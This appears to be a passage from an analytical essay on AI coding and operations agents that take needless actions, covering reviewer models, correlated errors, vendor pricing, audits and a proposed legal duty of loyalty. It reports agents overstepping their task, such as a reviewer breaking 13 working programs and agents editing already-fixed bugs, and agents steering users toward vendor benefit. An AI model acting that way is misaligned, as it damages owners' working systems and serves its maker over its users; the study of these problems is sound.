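When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 broken programs and broke 13 working ones. This is harmful overtreatment, and it happened even though the instructions allowed the reviewer to make no changes. The count excludes unnecessary rewrites that did no damage.

Review helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but a GPT-5.5 program reviewed by Claude cost 44 cents, while Claude alone cost 23 cents and did slightly better. A customer with access to the better model should probably have it do the work rather than review it.

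In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the code, another reviews it, and a third criticises the review. Only the writer may change the code, and only after the reviewer and the critic have settled on a verdict. This arrangement solved 75.2% of 500 real bugs, compared with 71.6% for a single agent. It solved 18 more bugs but used about 4.5 times as many tokens, so a vendor that bills by the token would earn far more from the review than from the extra repairs.

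Taking away the reviewer's power to edit did not always keep repairs small, because the reviewer could still cause needless work if the writer acted on every concern. One task was to add an option to a program that writes tables, and a single agent did this correctly in 24 lines. In the reviewed version, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user read a table back in. Nobody had requested that feature, but the critic let the concern through. The writer then added a function for reading tables and removed an existing setting, and the resulting 32-line patch failed the tests.

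In another task, the critic rejected the reviewer's diagnosis and pointed the writer to the real cause. The writer then wrote a working patch of about 20 lines, whereas a single agent had written 45 lines that didn't work. Qiu and Gill picked both cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases don't show which outcome is more common.

The reviewer and critic could also agree too easily. In a test of review comments, the critic found a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill then required both to support their objections with evidence from the code. This raised the score, which combines how many real problems the reviews found with how many of their comments were right, from 0.457 to 0.533. A single reviewer scored 0.495, which was better than the reviewer and critic did without the rule.

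A similar rule could require the diagnosing agent to produce a test that fails because of the bug before anyone attempts a repair. Finding no failing test would also have to count as a good result, because in FixedBench, telling agents to reproduce the bug reduced needless edits only when the instruction also permitted them to change nothing.

### Does another vendor help?

A second opinion is worth little if the second model is wrong in the same cases as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure was only about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company.

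Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. Suppose one model wrongly accepts a share *p* of false claims and another a share *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims that a server needs a restart, and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of these claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues measured within a model family by one method, both accept 9.8%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the share in this example to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate from 20% to 15% would reduce it further, to 6.8%.

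The benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Across 15 models with downloadable weights, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. These figures suggest choosing the second model for its accuracy rather than its maker, though they may differ for server logs because the models judged short factual claims.

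Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, nine such votes carry as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)), and adding more similar models would not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) similarly found, with 67 models from 21 providers, that combining models rarely beat the best single model without a strong signal of which one to trust on each question.

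Some evidence, however, favors using a different model as the second reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in code and documents that Claude had written. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The raw output of the Claude reviews is also missing, which makes this the weakest of these studies.

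Gorbett and colleagues describe an easy way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. An owner could ask each model, in separate sessions, whether a bug is still present and whether it is gone. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check can't detect a shared error when both models give consistent but wrong answers.

The better reason to use another vendor is that a company that sells only diagnoses makes no money from a restart. The two companies would need separate owners, as with the Texas mould firms. AI vendors could still get round such a rule by paying for referrals. They also earn money from each other in ordinary ways, such as renting out computing, so a buyer would need to know who pays whom.

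### Pay that doesn't depend on acting

Under a flat fee, the vendor earns nothing extra from a needless restart, just as a salaried obstetrician earned nothing extra from a caesarean. A flat fee does not prevent needless restarts that result from learned habits or honest errors.

With a flat fee, the risk is too little care, as it was for medical students who received a fixed sum per patient. An AI vendor on a flat fee saves money when its agent reads fewer logs or runs on a smaller model, and the customer may not notice. This is easier to prevent in software than in medicine, because a contract can name the model and the tests it must run, and the activity log shows whether it ran them. But a contract can't ensure that the model interprets the results well.

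If a separate company does the diagnosis, it should charge the same fee whether it recommends a repair or no action. Someone also needs to monitor the total price, which often drove patients away in Greiner and colleagues' experiment.

Many vendors already sell subscriptions, but nobody seems to have compared how often the same agent acts under two pricing schemes. Pricing could change how often the agent acts only through the vendor's choices, and the change could take months to appear, so a short trial that found no change would be weak evidence that pricing has no effect.

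### Auditing need afterwards

An engineer can keep a copy of the code from before a repair and run the bug's test on it later. If the test passes on the old code, the repair was probably unnecessary. The result doesn't depend on another model's opinion, so errors that models share matter much less.

Restarts are harder to audit because the fault may have disappeared by the time anyone looks. On services where a short failure does no harm, the owner could instead delay some restarts at random and see whether the fault clears without them. Suppose an agent proposes restarting a service 200 times a month, and the owner delays 20 of these restarts by half an hour. If memory use falls by itself in 8 of the 20 cases, about 40% of the restarts are needless. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%, so the owner would need several months of data. This experiment would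 estimate how often problems clear without intervention, which Microsoft's count of 35,000 mitigated incidents does not show.

An audit can help with all three causes of needless action, though it finds each action too late to prevent it. The owner can refuse to pay for needless repairs, the developer can add the cases to training, and engineers can see which missing data misled the agent. California does something similar when it grades emissions stations by how the cars they inspected do at the next test. Researchers have audited AI agents this way only in benchmarks such as FixedBench and the Microsoft study that undid patches block by block. Neither affected what a vendor earned.

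### Liability and a duty of loyalty

Liability for failed repairs does little to prevent overtreatment, but a contract can penalise needless repairs where an audit can prove them. If a vendor earns $5 per repair and the owner audits one repair in ten, the penalty must be more than $50 for needless repairs to lose money on average. That penalty alone would encourage the vendor to do too few repairs, so the contract would also need a penalty for faults the agent wrongly leaves unrepaired.

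Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to go further and impose a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The duty would fall on the companies that build and run agents, because software isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with. They doubt that courts would derive such a duty from existing law, so they ask Congress to create it, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. It would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only to the task the user has delegated. Companies would have four obligations:

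- They must disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They may not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They may use data from the task for other purposes only with informed consent.
- They must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The ban on steering is the most relevant to needless treatment. The proposal's example is a travel agent that books an expensive partner hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. A needless restart that the vendor bills for might also count, but the proposal is mainly about which product the user gets, not whether the user needs one.

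Enforcement would be difficult. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits won't be enough, because users can't see the steering and each loses only a little. They also want companies to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from instructions. A harmless restart that the user approved would not clearly fall into any of these categories. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would set up a registry of agent providers at the Commission and forbid agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment.

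Experience in medicine gives only limited reason to expect a duty of loyalty to work for AI agents. Doctors already have an ethical duty to put patients first, and many still recommend needless care when it pays. A duty of loyalty is also hard to apply to a bias that nobody notices, which obstetricians may have. It would help even less with an agent that learned to act too readily but earns its maker nothing by doing so, since there would be no conflict of interest to disclose.

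### The price of a stricter gate

Every design that holds an agent back will also block some useful repairs. FixedBench makes it possible to quantify this for one simple safeguard, an instruction that permits the agent to change nothing if it can't reproduce the bug.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 bug reports. Of these bugs, 300 are already fixed, 100 are partly fixed, and 600 are still open. The table applies the rates that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

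| | Bug report alone | With permission to change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Needless edits (300 fixed bugs) | 35% × 300 = 105 | 19.5% × 300 = 58.5 |
| Missed repairs (100 partly fixed bugs) | 70.7% × 100 = 70.7 | 81.3% × 100 = 81.3 |

The stricter instruction prevents 46.5 needless edits and causes 10.6 more missed repairs. The 600 open bugs hardly affect the comparison, because the agent fixes ordinary bugs about equally often under both instructions. The stricter instruction is worth using as long as a missed repair does less than about 4.4 times as much harm as a needless edit (46.5 ÷ 10.6). That is probably true for a misaligned button but almost certainly not for a security hole. With GPT-5.4 mini's rates, the ratio is about 5.2.

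The ratio depends heavily on the mix of reports. If 100 bugs were fixed and 300 partly fixed, the ratio would fall to about 0.5, and the stricter instruction would make sense only if a missed repair did less than half the harm of a needless edit. A company should therefore sample its own reports before adopting the rule.

Because Sonnet 4.6 rarely fixed such bugs under either instruction, the company loses only about 2.7 successful repairs. With that figure, the break-even ratio in the original example rises to about 17.

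These ratios apply to a stricter gate, not to separation, because the same agent still diagnoses and treats. A separate diagnosing model would have to reduce the 58.5 needless edits that remain. If it checked only the reports for which the agent proposes an edit, and the agent proposed one for all 600 open bugs, it would make about 677 checks. At $2.97 each, the price of the code review above, they would cost about $2,010. If the diagnosing model caught every remaining needless edit and blocked no useful ones, the checks would pay for themselves when a needless edit costs the company more than about $34, or 23 minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. If it caught only half of the needless edits, the break-even cost would be about $69 per edit.
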